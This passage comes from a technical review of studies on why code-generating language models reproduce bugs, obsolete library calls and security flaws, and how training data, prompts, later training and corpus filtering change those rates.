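With equal numbers of old-style and new-style functions, the same model would have scored about 48%. A model that always wrote the original programmer's call would match any sample almost perfectly, whatever it had learned about frequency.

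A model that ignored the context and matched the overall frequency would choose the old call in about 32% of cases after both old-style and new-style code. CodeGen-6b's odds of choosing it were about 70 times higher after old-style code. This fits the argument that a model learns how common a call is in similar contexts rather than in the whole corpus. However, all the functions were public, so a model may have seen some of them in training and remembered the next line.

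Wang and colleagues also report results by library. For each one, they measured how much the variable and function names in old-style and new-style code overlapped, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all in common). A high overlap means the context gives the model few clues about which call comes next. The table gives the old calls' share of the sample, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Library | Name overlap | Old calls' share of sampled functions | Old calls' share of completions (range across models) |
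|---|---|---|---|
| seaborn | 0.05 | 40% | 20–60% |
| NumPy | 0.06 | 16% | under 20% |
| scikit-learn | 0.06 | 45% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 0.08 | 24% | under 25% |
| SciPy | 0.09 | 14% | 30–50% |
| PyTorch | 0.13 | 42% | 50–70% |
| Pandas | 0.19 | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 0.67 | 61% | 40–100% |

The frequency of old calls in public code is at best a loose guide to how often models write them. Old calls were about three times as common in the scikit-learn sample as in the SciPy sample, yet the models used them more often for SciPy. Name overlap is a somewhat better guide, as completions generally contained more old calls for the four libraries with the highest overlap. Wang and colleagues give an example from PyTorch, whose developers moved `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Code that uses one looks much like code that uses the other, so the surrounding code gives the model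 little basis for choosing between them.

The models wrote many old calls for SciPy and PyTorch, although greedy decoding should have produced almost none if, without clues from the context, it picks whichever call is more common. One likely reason is that the sample is newer than the models' training data. PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021, and CodeGen came out less than a year later, so the old call was probably much more common in its training data than in a search of public code in 2024. In a related result for Rust, mentioned in the review by He and colleagues, models solved 56.1% of tasks using functions they could have learned in training and 32.5% of tasks using later ones. A proper comparison would need a corpus from the same period as the model's training data.

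Some of these rates also depend on very few completions. The Pandas and Transformers samples had only 138 and 163 functions, and most models used one call or the other in fewer than half of their answers.

### Completing lines that programmers got wrong

Other researchers have started from known bugs. They take a file containing a programmer's mistake, delete everything from the mistake onwards and have a model continue. They then compare the model's code with both the original bug and the later fix. The preceding lines are the same whether the model repeats the bug or writes the fix, so this design controls for context better than comparing overall rates.

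In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 16,899 Java bugs. Programmers had fixed each bug by changing one statement, such as a call to the wrong function. The researchers selected the bugs from 63,923 fixes in 1,000 popular projects, removing duplicates and cases where the programmer had changed anything else at the same time.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs in Java projects, and then tested two of the models on a newer collection called ConDefects. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) applied the same method to 153 security vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects.

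The table counts only completions that exactly matched the bug or the fix.

| Bugs tested | Model | Matched the bug | Matched the fix | Bug's share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,899 simple Java bugs | Codex (largest version) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 66% |
| 16,899 simple Java bugs | CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 4,299 | 3,296 | 57% |
| 546 bugs from Defects4J | GPT-4o | 152 | 151 | 50% |
| 1,899 bugs from ConDefects | GPT-4o | 117 | 212 | 36% |
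| 153 C and C++ vulnerabilities | Copilot | 35 | 31 | 53% |

Each of the nine models Jesse and colleagues tested wrote between 1.3 and 2.1 bugs for every fix. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the largest Codex model did no better than a PolyCoder model with 2.6 billion parameters. Counting only exact matches somewhat overstates the problem. In a manual check of 401 completions from that Codex model that matched neither the bug nor the fix, 19 were equivalent to the fix and 14 to the bug. If the sample is representative, that model's ratio of bugs to fixes falls from 1.96 to about 1.75.

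The choice of bugs also affects the result. In Jesse and colleagues' study, the smallest CodeGen model, with 350 million parameters, wrote almost two bugs for every fix. But in Guo and colleagues' study, a CodeGen model of the same size matched the fix slightly more often than the bug (30 times versus 26).

The researchers tested Codex only in places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the result does not mean that models generally write twice as many bugs as correct lines. In ordinary code, simple bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines, according to earlier work that Jesse and colleagues cite.

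Choosing places this way would inflate a model's measured error rate even if the model made mistakes exactly as often as programmers do. Suppose programmers make a mistake in 2% of easy lines and 40% of hard ones. If they write 1,000 of each, they produce 20 bugs in easy lines and 400 in hard ones. A model with the same error rates would reproduce 2% of the first group and 40% of the second, or about 38% of the 420 bugs, although its error rate over all 2,000 lines is 21%.

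The same selection undermines the main conclusion of Asare and colleagues, that Copilot is less likely than human developers to introduce the same vulnerabilities. Three coders reviewed the completions that exactly matched neither the bug nor the fix, and classified some as one or the other. This brought the totals to 51 vulnerable, 39 fixed and 63 neither, so Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in 33% of cases. The programmers had written it in 100% of cases only because the researchers chose cases where they had. A second group of programmers, given the same unfinished files, would also have avoided many of the vulnerabilities.

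The difference between 51 and 39 is small enough to be chance. The remaining 63 completions may contain other vulnerabilities, which the researchers did not look for.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues paired each bug with a line of correct code that had a similar structure, from the same file where possible. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly in 30% of these ordinary cases, but reproduced the fix in only 12% of the buggy ones. It wrote the original bug in another 11% of the buggy cases, which explains part of the gap. Even if those count as correct predictions of what a programmer wrote, the total is only 23%, so the buggy lines were probably harder to predict in the first place. Models and programmers may therefore make mistakes in the same places partly because those places are difficult for both.

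### Memorised bugs and misleading contexts

Guo and colleagues report in their abstract that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but their results table lists 415 identical bugs out of 1,043, or 40%. For GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%, which they attribute to memorised training data.

Of GPT-4o's 177 completions classed as correct, 151 (85%) were identical to the historical fix. Because the model copied fixes about as often as bugs, the 82.61% figure doesn't show a particular tendency to memorise bugs.

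However, there is good evidence that GPT-4o had memorised much of this benchmark. It exactly reproduced either the bug or the fix in 56% of the buggy cases, but only 34% of the ordinary lines. The other six models reproduced ordinary lines more often than they reproduced the bug or the fix. Defects4J publishes the buggy and fixed versions of each program, and researchers use it widely, so both versions have probably spread to many places online.

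The newer bugs in ConDefects, which date from October 2021 to September 2023, were less likely to be in the training data. The share of GPT-4o's buggy completions that were identical to the original bugs fell to 21% on this collection. Reduced memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the two collections contain different kinds of programs.

Guo and colleagues emphasise that correct and buggy completions stayed about even, at 542 to 567, and were also about even for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering. On Defects4J, the seven original models averaged 151 correct and 149 buggy completions. But these totals include lines that only resemble the bug or the fix. The researchers compared the text of each such line with both versions and counted it with the closer one.

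A bug and its fix often differ by a single name or symbol. A completion with a different error is then almost equally similar to both, so a trivial detail can decide whether it is counted as the bug or the fix. Classifying many such completions could produce an even split regardless of what the model had learned. But among completions on ConDefects that exactly matched one or the other, GPT-4o wrote the fix nearly twice as often as the bug.

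The even split also persisted at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. This is consistent with the earlier prediction about temperature, because increases in some errors and decreases in others can cancel out in the total.

One of the Defects4J bugs shows why memory and context are hard to separate. A Java program needed to read from two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but the programmer wrote `p1` both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorised the line or just repeated a name that already appeared in the code.

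The simple bugs are better evidence that a model can write a bug without copying it from the project it is completing. Programmers had fixed all of them by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later. If that data had included only the latest version of each project, it would have contained the fixes. Yet Codex wrote the bugs about twice as often as the fixes. Old versions may have survived in forks and other copies, as many vulnerable files do, so this doesn't completely rule out copying.

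The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer, taking programmers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for bugs where Codex wrote the fix. Long-lived bugs have more time to be copied, so Codex may have reproduced them because they were more frequent in its training data. But a bug can also survive because it looks right to reviewers, and a model may also assign a high probability to a line that looks right. Without a count of the copies in the training data, either explanation could be correct.

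Copilot's results don't fit a simple explanation based on copying either. Copilot matched the historical bug or fix exactly in 43% of cases, although GitHub had reported that only about 1% of its suggestions copied long snippets from the training data. Asare and colleagues could not confirm that Copilot had memorised the files. But they prompted it with unfinished files from public projects, which are more likely than ordinary requests to trigger a memorised continuation.

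Copilot wrote the fix in 16% of cases for vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% for those from 2019, while the share of cases in which it wrote the vulnerable code stayed at about a third. If it recalled fixes according to how widely they had spread, it should have done better on the older vulnerabilities, whose fixes had had more time to spread. The 2019 figure comes from only 32 cases, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the trend.

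Jesse and colleagues provide more direct evidence that context matters, because they changed the prompt without retraining the models. They used another model to generate a comment from the corrected code and inserted it above the missing line. Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.96 to 1.03. Some of the improvement probably came from the comment revealing the fix.

A comment generated from the buggy line was a harder test. It still lowered Codex's ratio, to about 1.6, but raised the ratio for all seven models outside the Codex family. The researchers suspect that comments lead Codex to draw on well-documented code, which may contain fewer mistakes. If so, adding a comment changes which training code counts as similar to the prompt, and therefore which prevalence of flaws is relevant.

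### Differences between kinds of flaw

An overall rate can be nearly even while the rates for individual flaws differ greatly. Copilot wrote more vulnerable versions than fixes, and most of the difference came from weaknesses where a program fails to check or clean its input. It wrote ten vulnerable versions and no fixes in that group, compared with 41 vulnerable versions and 39 fixes in all the other groups combined.

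Ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the earlier argument that the most common version of a piece of code can be one that lacks a check. In one case, the fix added a line that picked a processor before the program read its settings. Copilot left out that line and went straight to reading the settings, as the original programmer had.

However, the test may have made such omissions more likely. When a vulnerability consisted of a missing line, the researchers ended the prompt where that line belonged. Copilot would then write the vulnerable version if it just continued with the next step of the program, whereas writing the fix required it to recognise that something was missing. The prompt doesn't favour the vulnerable version in this way when the flaw involves writing the wrong line.

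For other weaknesses, the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Copilot did slightly better than even on integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space set aside for it. That result rests on about five completions, so it is weak evidence against *Broken by Default*, which found that models repeatedly failed to guard against overflow.

Guo and colleagues also found differences between kinds of statement. When the models declared a variable, correct completions outnumbered buggy ones by about 2.6 to 1. When they called a method, buggy completions were about twice as common as correct ones, although there were only 31 such completions across all seven models. A method call can go wrong in more ways, since the programmer has to choose the right method and give it the right values.

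Differences like these could test the frequency hypothesis if researchers also knew how common each kind of mistake was in the training data. If C programmers leave out input checks in most of the places that need them, but seldom make the other mistakes, frequency could explain why Copilot did so badly on input checks. But Asare and colleagues had no access to Copilot's training data, and the experiment with chatbots and the Node.js file server had the same limitation. Jesse and colleagues also had no counts of their 16 bug types in Codex's training data.

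## The effect of surrounding code and of instructions

A model that writes a flaw may also be able to write the secure version. It may have learned both from its training data, and which one it writes could depend on the code already in the prompt, whether the prompt states the relevant requirement, or training after pretraining.

This explanation overlaps with frequency matching, because the prompt determines which training code counts as similar. The practical question is how much the flaw rate can change while the pretraining data stays the same. If one line in a prompt can make a common flaw rare in the model's output, the flaw's share of the corpus is a poor predictor of what a particular user will get.

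### Flawed code in the prompt

Researchers at OpenAI tested the effect of flawed context on Codex in 2021, using ordinary bugs instead of security flaws. They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 HumanEval problems, with mistakes such as a loop that stops one step early. Each prompt contained three solved problems followed by a new one. Codex wrote more bugs when the three solutions were wrong than when they were right, and the gap was wider in larger models. It helped only a little to add a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its default output was below its ability.

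A model can write flawed code even when the surrounding code doesn't contain the flaw. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot unfinished programs to complete, and about 40% of its 1,689 completions were insecure. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model to Breach* that the unfinished programs did not contain the weakness being tested.

*SoK* tested the effect of flawed context using real vulnerabilities. The researchers took 200 C and C++ functions that covered 75 kinds of weakness. They showed each of six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of a function, and asked it to write a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same kind of weakness as the original.

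| Model | Flawed after a patched example | Flawed after a vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% |

The vulnerable examples raised the rate by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models do not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example. They report similar results with other prompts, including one that instructed the model to copy the example's approach to checking input.

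The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With 200 functions per condition, a difference for one model would need to be at least about 10 points to be significant, and the differences for all six models were in the same direction. The paper reports that each model produced, on average, 47.8 flaws that were absent after the patched example, and did not produce 31.2 that were present after it. Those counts imply a gap of about 8 points, which doesn't fit the average of 3.3 in the table.

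An unreliable judge would also hide part of any real effect. If it catches a share *t* of the flawed functions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (t - f) \times \text{true gap}.$$

In another experiment in the same paper, language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 at spotting vulnerable functions, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.5. If a judge caught 65% of flaws and wrongly flagged 35% of sound functions, a true gap of 11 points would be measured as 3.3. The judge in the exposure test may have been more accurate than that, because its prompt named the weakness to look for.

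The researchers also conclude that secure examples don't help. But every model received an example of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether a patched example is better than none. The models also had little opportunity to imitate the examples, since a function that solves a different problem may have no place for the same flaw.

Context seems to matter more when the model is continuing the same piece of work. In the study of obsolete library calls, models were far more likely to write an old call inside a function written in the old style. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, reports a similar pattern in deserialisation, which turns stored data back into program objects. Some Python loaders run commands hidden in the data, and models tended to reuse an unsafe loader when the prompt contained one.

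Even names and comments can affect whether a model writes secure code. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) describes an earlier check of CyberSecEval, a widely used security benchmark. Some of the benchmark's prompts could be answered only with insecure code, and dropping them raised the share of secure answers by 10.4 percentage points. Removing names and comments that hinted at a flaw raised it by 17.7 points.

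Many assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that notes recording insecure coding habits raised the average rate of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. The effect could be much larger than in *SoK*, perhaps because a stored preference is closer to an instruction than to an example.

### Asking for secure code

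Programmers rarely mention security when they ask for code. *WildCode Revisited* examined 1,214 English conversations in which an analyser had flagged ChatGPT's code, and classified only six of the users' follow-up messages as being about secure coding. The code a model writes by default therefore matters a great deal, even if the model can write better code when asked.

*Broken by Default* tested how much it helps to ask for secure code. Its authors, who founded the company that makes the code analyser COBALT, gave five models 50 programming tasks from security-sensitive areas, then repeated the tasks with instructions to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. COBALT flagged 162 of the 250 answers (64.8%) without the instructions and 152 (60.8%) with them. The flagged share fell from 66% to 54% for Mistral Large and from 66% to 58% for GPT-4o, didn't change for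 Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose slightly for Llama 3.3. With 50 answers per model, a single answer shifts a model's result by 2 points, so only the larger changes mean much.

The instructions helped a little with passwords and encryption but made essentially no difference to memory allocation in C. The typical flaw was a line like this, which reserves space for *n* integers of four bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
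```

Suppose *n* is 1,073,741,825. Multiplying it by 4, the number of bytes in an integer, gives 4,294,967,300, which is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 4. The program therefore reserves room for one integer but writes more than a billion, running past that space into memory used for other data. The secure version checks the size of *n* first.

The paper did not test its explanation that models learned from public C code to omit the check. It neither counted such checks in a corpus nor trained a model on code with more of them.

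The definition of the flaw also allows another explanation. COBALT assumes that *n* can take any value and that the program multiplies in 32 bits. On a 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the same value of *n* would not wrap around, and a programmer or a model might reasonably leave out the check. Running the code confirmed six of seven findings, but those seven were specifically selected, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

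Other tests have found larger effects. In the experiment with Node.js file servers, asking for a secure server from the start reduced the share of vulnerable servers from 95% to 70%. The effect may be larger here because path traversal is a well-known attack with a standard defence, whereas few programmers think about overflow when they allocate memory.

*WildCode Revisited* also tested different wordings of 1,126 real requests with five newer models. The wording had only a small effect on which kinds of flaw appeared (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1). Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably make the flaws less severe. Giving it an analyser's warnings about the earlier code worked best for most models. However, the paper measured the average severity of the flaws, not their number, so a prompt that removed nine flaws out of ten could have left that average unchanged.

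### Recognising a flaw and still writing it

When the models in *Broken by Default* reviewed their own flawed code, they caught 70 of 89 flaws, from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. The paper concludes that the models can recognize these flaws but do not apply that knowledge when writing code.

The test included no secure code, however, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, asked models about both vulnerable and secure functions. Claude correctly labelled 63% of the vulnerable ones but only 43% of the secure ones, so a test with only vulnerable code would have overstated its accuracy.

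Yu and colleagues found better evidence that the network contains information about vulnerabilities. As a model processes code, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Yu's team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. They covered nine kinds of weakness, with roughly 50 to 150 training examples for each.

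| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Accuracy when asked directly | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51% | 69% |
| 7 billion | 49% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 82% |

Guessing would score 50%. (The largest model scored lower, partly because many of its answers did not follow the required format.) The activations therefore contain information about security that the models' answers don't show. This doesn't prove that the models use the information when writing code. The probe could also be detecting something that merely accompanies security fixes, such as extra checks of any kind.

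To test whether the information affects what a model writes, the researchers changed the activations during generation. In the simplest version, they calculated the average difference between secure and vulnerable code,

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{s}_{\text{vulnerable}},$$

and added it whenever the probe detected a risk. They made the correction smaller as the answer grew longer, because large accumulated changes damaged the code.

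The most effective version of the correction raised the secure share of the 7-billion-parameter model's code from 76.8% to 85.7% and its HumanEval score from 79.9% to 81.2%. The other two models gained at most 1.2 percentage points. Reversing the correction should have made the code less secure, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, two of the four versions lowered the secure share by about a percentage point and the other two raised it. Yu and colleagues suspect that corrections for different weaknesses partly cancelled out. Until somebody tests that, the experiment is only modest evidence that the model has a usable internal measure of security.

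A model that can recognise a flaw does not write it out of ignorance, but may still write it because the flaw is common in the training data. Public text contains many queries built by joining strings, and also many warnings against them. A model trained on both would learn to write such queries where programmers usually do, and to criticise them where reviewers usually do. Frequency matching therefore predicts this gap between writing and reviewing, as long as the two tasks count as different contexts.

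One practical approach is to have the model review and revise its code. Datta and colleagues tested this on five open models with 1,404 tasks. After each attempt, they gave the model an analyser's findings and asked for a new version. The share of code rated secure rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds, with most of the improvement in the first. The same analyser supplied the feedback and scored the results, so some of the gain could have come from removing the patterns it looks for without fixing every underlying problem.

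### Current rates by language and weakness

Insecure output is still common in late 2026, and the rate depends heavily on the programming language. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, C had the highest vulnerability rate of the main languages for 27 of the 32 models. C also had the highest rate when the researchers compared only the 15 weaknesses tested in every main language.

Some weaknesses were almost universal. Models nearly always failed to clean user input before writing it to a log or to the header of a web response, whatever the language. For others, the language made a large difference:

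- Path traversal was clearly less common in Go than in other languages.
- Programs in Go and C often failed to verify digital signatures properly. Python programs seldom did, because the Python library makes the programmer fix the verification method in advance.
- Unsafe deserialisation was common in Python, where models reused the loader in the prompt.

The researchers conclude that models choose the most direct solution the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. This is hard to separate from the effect of how often a flaw appears in the training data, because programmers also tend to choose the most direct solution. A library that is secure by default should make flaws rarer in both public code and a model's output.

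Tests that attack working programs also show high rates of vulnerability. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, attacks in the BaxBench benchmark succeeded against about half of the web back ends that worked correctly. In SusVibes, which gives coding agents tasks from real projects, most working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. These published results may not describe the newest models.

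Datta and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for open models from 2024 and earlier. The table shows the share of first answers, before any feedback, that they counted as insecure.

| Language | Insecure answers (range across five models) |
|---|---|
| C# | 41–45% |
| C | 33–41% |
| JavaScript | 30–39% |
| Java | 28–37% |
| Rust | 21–36% |
| C++ | 17–30% |
| PHP | 21–27% |
| Python | 12–22% |

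These figures include incomplete answers, which the researchers counted as insecure. Among the most common weaknesses in the test, predictable random numbers appeared most often, in 45% to 53% of the relevant answers. SQL injection appeared in 26% to 38%, and hard-coded passwords in 7% to 17%.

*Broken by Default* reports higher rates than Datta and colleagues. Across seven models and 500 tasks, its analyser, COBALT, flagged 87% of answers for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling (including SQL injection), 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. The two studies used different tasks and analysers, so the higher rates don't show that models became less secure.

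### What later training changes

Comparing a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version isolates the effect of later training better than comparing different companies' models, because both versions have the same pretraining data. Vallez and colleagues made this comparison on 17 Python tasks from the Copilot study, sampling 25 completions per task at temperature 0.2 and checking the valid ones with CodeQL.

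| Model | Insecure share, before instruction tuning | Insecure share, after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder-2 15B | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 28.2% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 20.9% | 16.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 27.5% | 37.4% |

In the first three models, instruction tuning cut the odds of a flaw to between a quarter and a third of their previous level. In CodeLlama 70B, it raised the odds by more than half, even though Meta had used a security benchmark to improve that model. Pretraining frequency cannot explain these changes, so counting flaws in the pretraining corpus would not have predicted how often the finished models wrote them.

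The test may exaggerate the size of the changes. With only 17 tasks, one task that goes from always flawed to always secure moves the rate by about 6 percentage points. At temperature 0.2, a small shift in the model's probabilities can cause that change if the flawed and secure versions were almost equally likely. Vallez and colleagues also did not check whether the completions did what the task required.

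The effect on individual flaws may be much more uneven than these totals suggest. The researchers rewrote the same tasks as plain English requests, with ten rewordings of each, and gave them to seven instruction-tuned models. They scored each task by combining how often the flaw appeared, how severe it was and how likely the request's wording was. For the three SQL injection tasks, no model scored above 1.6, and most scored zero. One path traversal task scored about 7 for every model. SQL queries built by joining strings may have become rare in responses to simple Python requests, while path traversal, an equally old flaw, remained common. Without the same scores for the pretrained versions, it's unclear how much of that difference comes from later training.

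Later training can also affect security by accident. In a separate experiment, *SoK* fine-tuned two models on 2,000 online comments unrelated to code, and reported 16% more vulnerabilities after harmless comments and 34% more after toxic ones. These figures combine Bandit's security findings with errors and warnings from Pylint, which looks mainly for ordinary mistakes. In one matched pair of Llama models, the combined rate was 14.9% after harmless comments and 18.4% after toxic ones, while Bandit's share of it fell from 1.2% to 0.95%. The whole increase in that pair came from Pylint, so it is poor evidence that security declined.

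Differences in flaw rates between companies' models are harder to interpret. Most of these models learn from much the same public code, so large differences suggest that something else matters, and later training is an obvious candidate. But the differences could also arise because companies filter their data differently, add private code and train models of different sizes.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared code written by people and by several models. Within each programming language, the same few weaknesses were the most common whoever wrote the code, but their frequency varied between writers by up to a factor of ten. This is roughly what one would expect if public code determined which flaws are most common and later training raised or lowered the frequency of all of them together. But the same weaknesses could also come out on top just because the analyser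 has more rules for some flaws than for others.

However, later training does not seem to change every flaw by the same factor. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Google's Flash models almost never wrote Go or Python code that allowed cross-site scripting. But when Gemini 3.7 Flash did the same kind of task in C, every plausible program it wrote was insecure. Go and Python have standard functions for making text safe to display in a web page. C has none, so a model writing C has to detect the risk and write the protective code itself.

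## Removing, down-weighting or replacing flawed code

Developers can delete flawed examples from the public code a model learns from, give them less weight in training, or replace them with sound ones. They can use simple arithmetic to predict how much each method should change the conditional prevalence of a flaw. They can then train one model on the edited data and another on the original to test whether flawed code causes flawed output, which audits of finished models can't do.

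### How much a filter lowers the insecure share

A filter usually consists of a static analyser that scans the corpus and a script that drops whatever it flags. Suppose the filter catches a share *r* of the flawed examples of a task and wrongly drops a share *f* of the sound ones. If the insecure share was *p*, it becomes

$$p' = \frac{(1-r)\,p}{(1-r)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}.$$

The earlier corpus has 10,000 database queries, 6,000 of which join strings. A filter that catches 70% of the joined queries (*r* = 0.7) and wrongly drops 20% of the secure ones (*f* = 0.2) leaves 1,800 joined and 3,200 secure. The insecure share falls from 60% to 36%. This filter multiplies the odds of the flaw by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), or 0.375, whatever the starting share.

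The sampling temperature affects how much this changes the output. The table describes an idealized model that matches frequencies exactly and makes the choice with a single token.

| Insecure share of the data, before and after filtering | Insecure output at temperature 1 | Insecure output at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 77% | 90% → 77% | over 99% both times |
| 60% → 36% | 60% → 36% | 88% → 5% |
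| 30% → 14% | 30% → 14% | 1% → under 1% |

At low temperatures, the same filter can nearly eliminate one flaw and have no visible effect on another. If a flaw appears in 90% of the examples and the filter also removes 20% of the sound ones, it has to remove more than 91% of the flawed ones to bring the flaw below half of the remaining data.

If *r* and *f* are equal, the insecure share doesn't change. This could happen with Bandit, which warns about both the risky and the safer way for a Python program to start another program. Removing everything it flags would delete most examples of this task, and the model would have to rely on loosely similar code or on earlier training.

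Few researchers have measured how many flaws their analyser misses. One exception, cited by He et al., is the detector in the CyberSecEval benchmark. A manual check found that 96% of its warnings were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure patterns its 189 rules describe. If both figures held for database queries, removing the queries it flags would lower the insecure share from 60% to about 25%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the 79% doesn't account for flaws that no rule covers.

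Filtering also leaves the model with fewer examples of the task. The filter in the first example deletes half of the database queries, although these are only 0.5% of the functions in the corpus. A general test such as HumanEval would probably not detect any harm, because its short, self-contained problems don't involve databases.

Researchers can also miss flaws if they use the same analyser to filter the training data and to score the output. Suppose the 1,800 surviving joined queries are all split over two lines, a form the analyser can't recognise. A second scan of the filtered corpus would find no joined queries, although they make up 36% of the total. A model trained on this corpus would tend to write the split form, and the analyser would miss that too. The measured flaw rate could fall to zero while more than a third of the model's queries were still open to attack.

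### Weights and duplicates

Instead of deleting a flawed example, a training program can multiply its loss by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. For the database query, the average loss is then

$$L(q) = -0.6\,w\,\log q \;-\; 0.4\,\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when *q* = 0.6*w*/(0.6*w* + 0.4). The weight simply multiplies the odds, so a weight of a quarter lowers the model's insecure share from 60% to 27%.

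That assumes perfect labels. If an analyser decides which examples get the lower weight, it will miss some flawed ones and catch some sound ones, and the odds change by the factor

$$\frac{1 - r(1-w)}{1 - f(1-w)}.$$

With the same analyser as before, giving flagged functions a weight of a quarter lowers the share only to 46%, compared with 36% for deletion, but the model still learns something from those functions, including the ones flagged by mistake. The training program could also apply the weight only to the flawed line, since analysers such as Semgrep report which lines triggered a warning. A model could then learn the name and structure of `find_user` without learning to join the string.

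Deduplication also changes prevalence, though its usual purpose is to save computing time and reduce memorisation. If flawed examples have on average *c* times as many copies as sound ones, removing the extra copies divides the odds of the flaw by *c*. In the earlier example of 100 programmers, copying one popular insecure lookup 900 times raised the insecure share from 60% to 96%, and deduplication would bring it back to 60%. If the copied lookup had been secure, the insecure share would have fallen to 6%, and deduplication would raise it back to 60%.

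In Fischer and colleagues' study of Android apps, copying raised the share of insecure code for encrypted connections and lowered it for shared-key encryption. Deduplicating a corpus with the same pattern would make insecure connection code less common and insecure shared-key encryption more common.

Tools that remove near-duplicates can also discard fixes. The secure and insecure versions of `find_user` differ in one line, so such a tool may treat them as copies and keep only one. If it keeps whichever it found first, that may be the insecure version.

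About 0.02% of files in the smaller edition of The Stack v2 have known vulnerabilities, compared with 0.07% in the full edition, based on counts by Jahanshahi and Mockus. Deduplication may not be the reason for the difference, because the smaller edition also covers fewer programming languages and went through other filters.

### Fine-tuning on filtered functions

Improta and colleagues ran the largest test of filtering. Their first model, described earlier, was trained on 4.4 million Python functions, of which Semgrep had flagged 4.98%. Before training the second, they deleted the 219,723 flagged functions and another 37,253 with syntax errors, leaving 94% of the data. Both models started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions.

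Filtering cut the share of functions that Semgrep flagged from 5.85% to 2.16%. Syntax errors fell only slightly, from 7.13% to 6.68%. The model trained without filtering solved 51% of the HumanEval problems and the one trained with it solved 50%, a difference well within chance.

The paper also reports an odds ratio of 6.37, and says that the first model had six times higher odds of producing a low-quality function. This figure answers a different question. It comes from McNemar's test, which ignores every description where both models wrote flagged code or neither did. If *b* is the number of descriptions where only the first model's code was flagged and *c* the number where only the second's was, then

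$$\frac{b}{c} = 6.37, \qquad b - c = 551{,}641 \times (5.85\% - 2.16\%) \approx 20{,}400.$$

Solving these gives about 24,100 and 3,800. Where only one of the two models had the problem, it was the first about six times as often as the second. The ordinary odds ratio, calculated from the two overall rates, is 2.8.

The same numbers imply that both models wrote flagged code for about 8,100 descriptions. So about a third of the second model's flagged functions were for descriptions where the first model's code was not flagged.

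Security improved less than you would expect from the headline figure. The paper gives the total number of problems and the percentage in each category, which together give the following counts. One function can have several problems.

| Kind of problem | Model as released | Fine-tuned on all the data | Fine-tuned on filtered data | Change due to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
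| Good practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All, including minor categories | 62,700 | 73,300 | 22,500 | −69% |

Filtering removed about 69% of all problems but only 45% of security problems, so the share of problems that involved security rose from 7% to 12%. Most of the problems removed were mistakes such as leaving out the parentheses in a function call.

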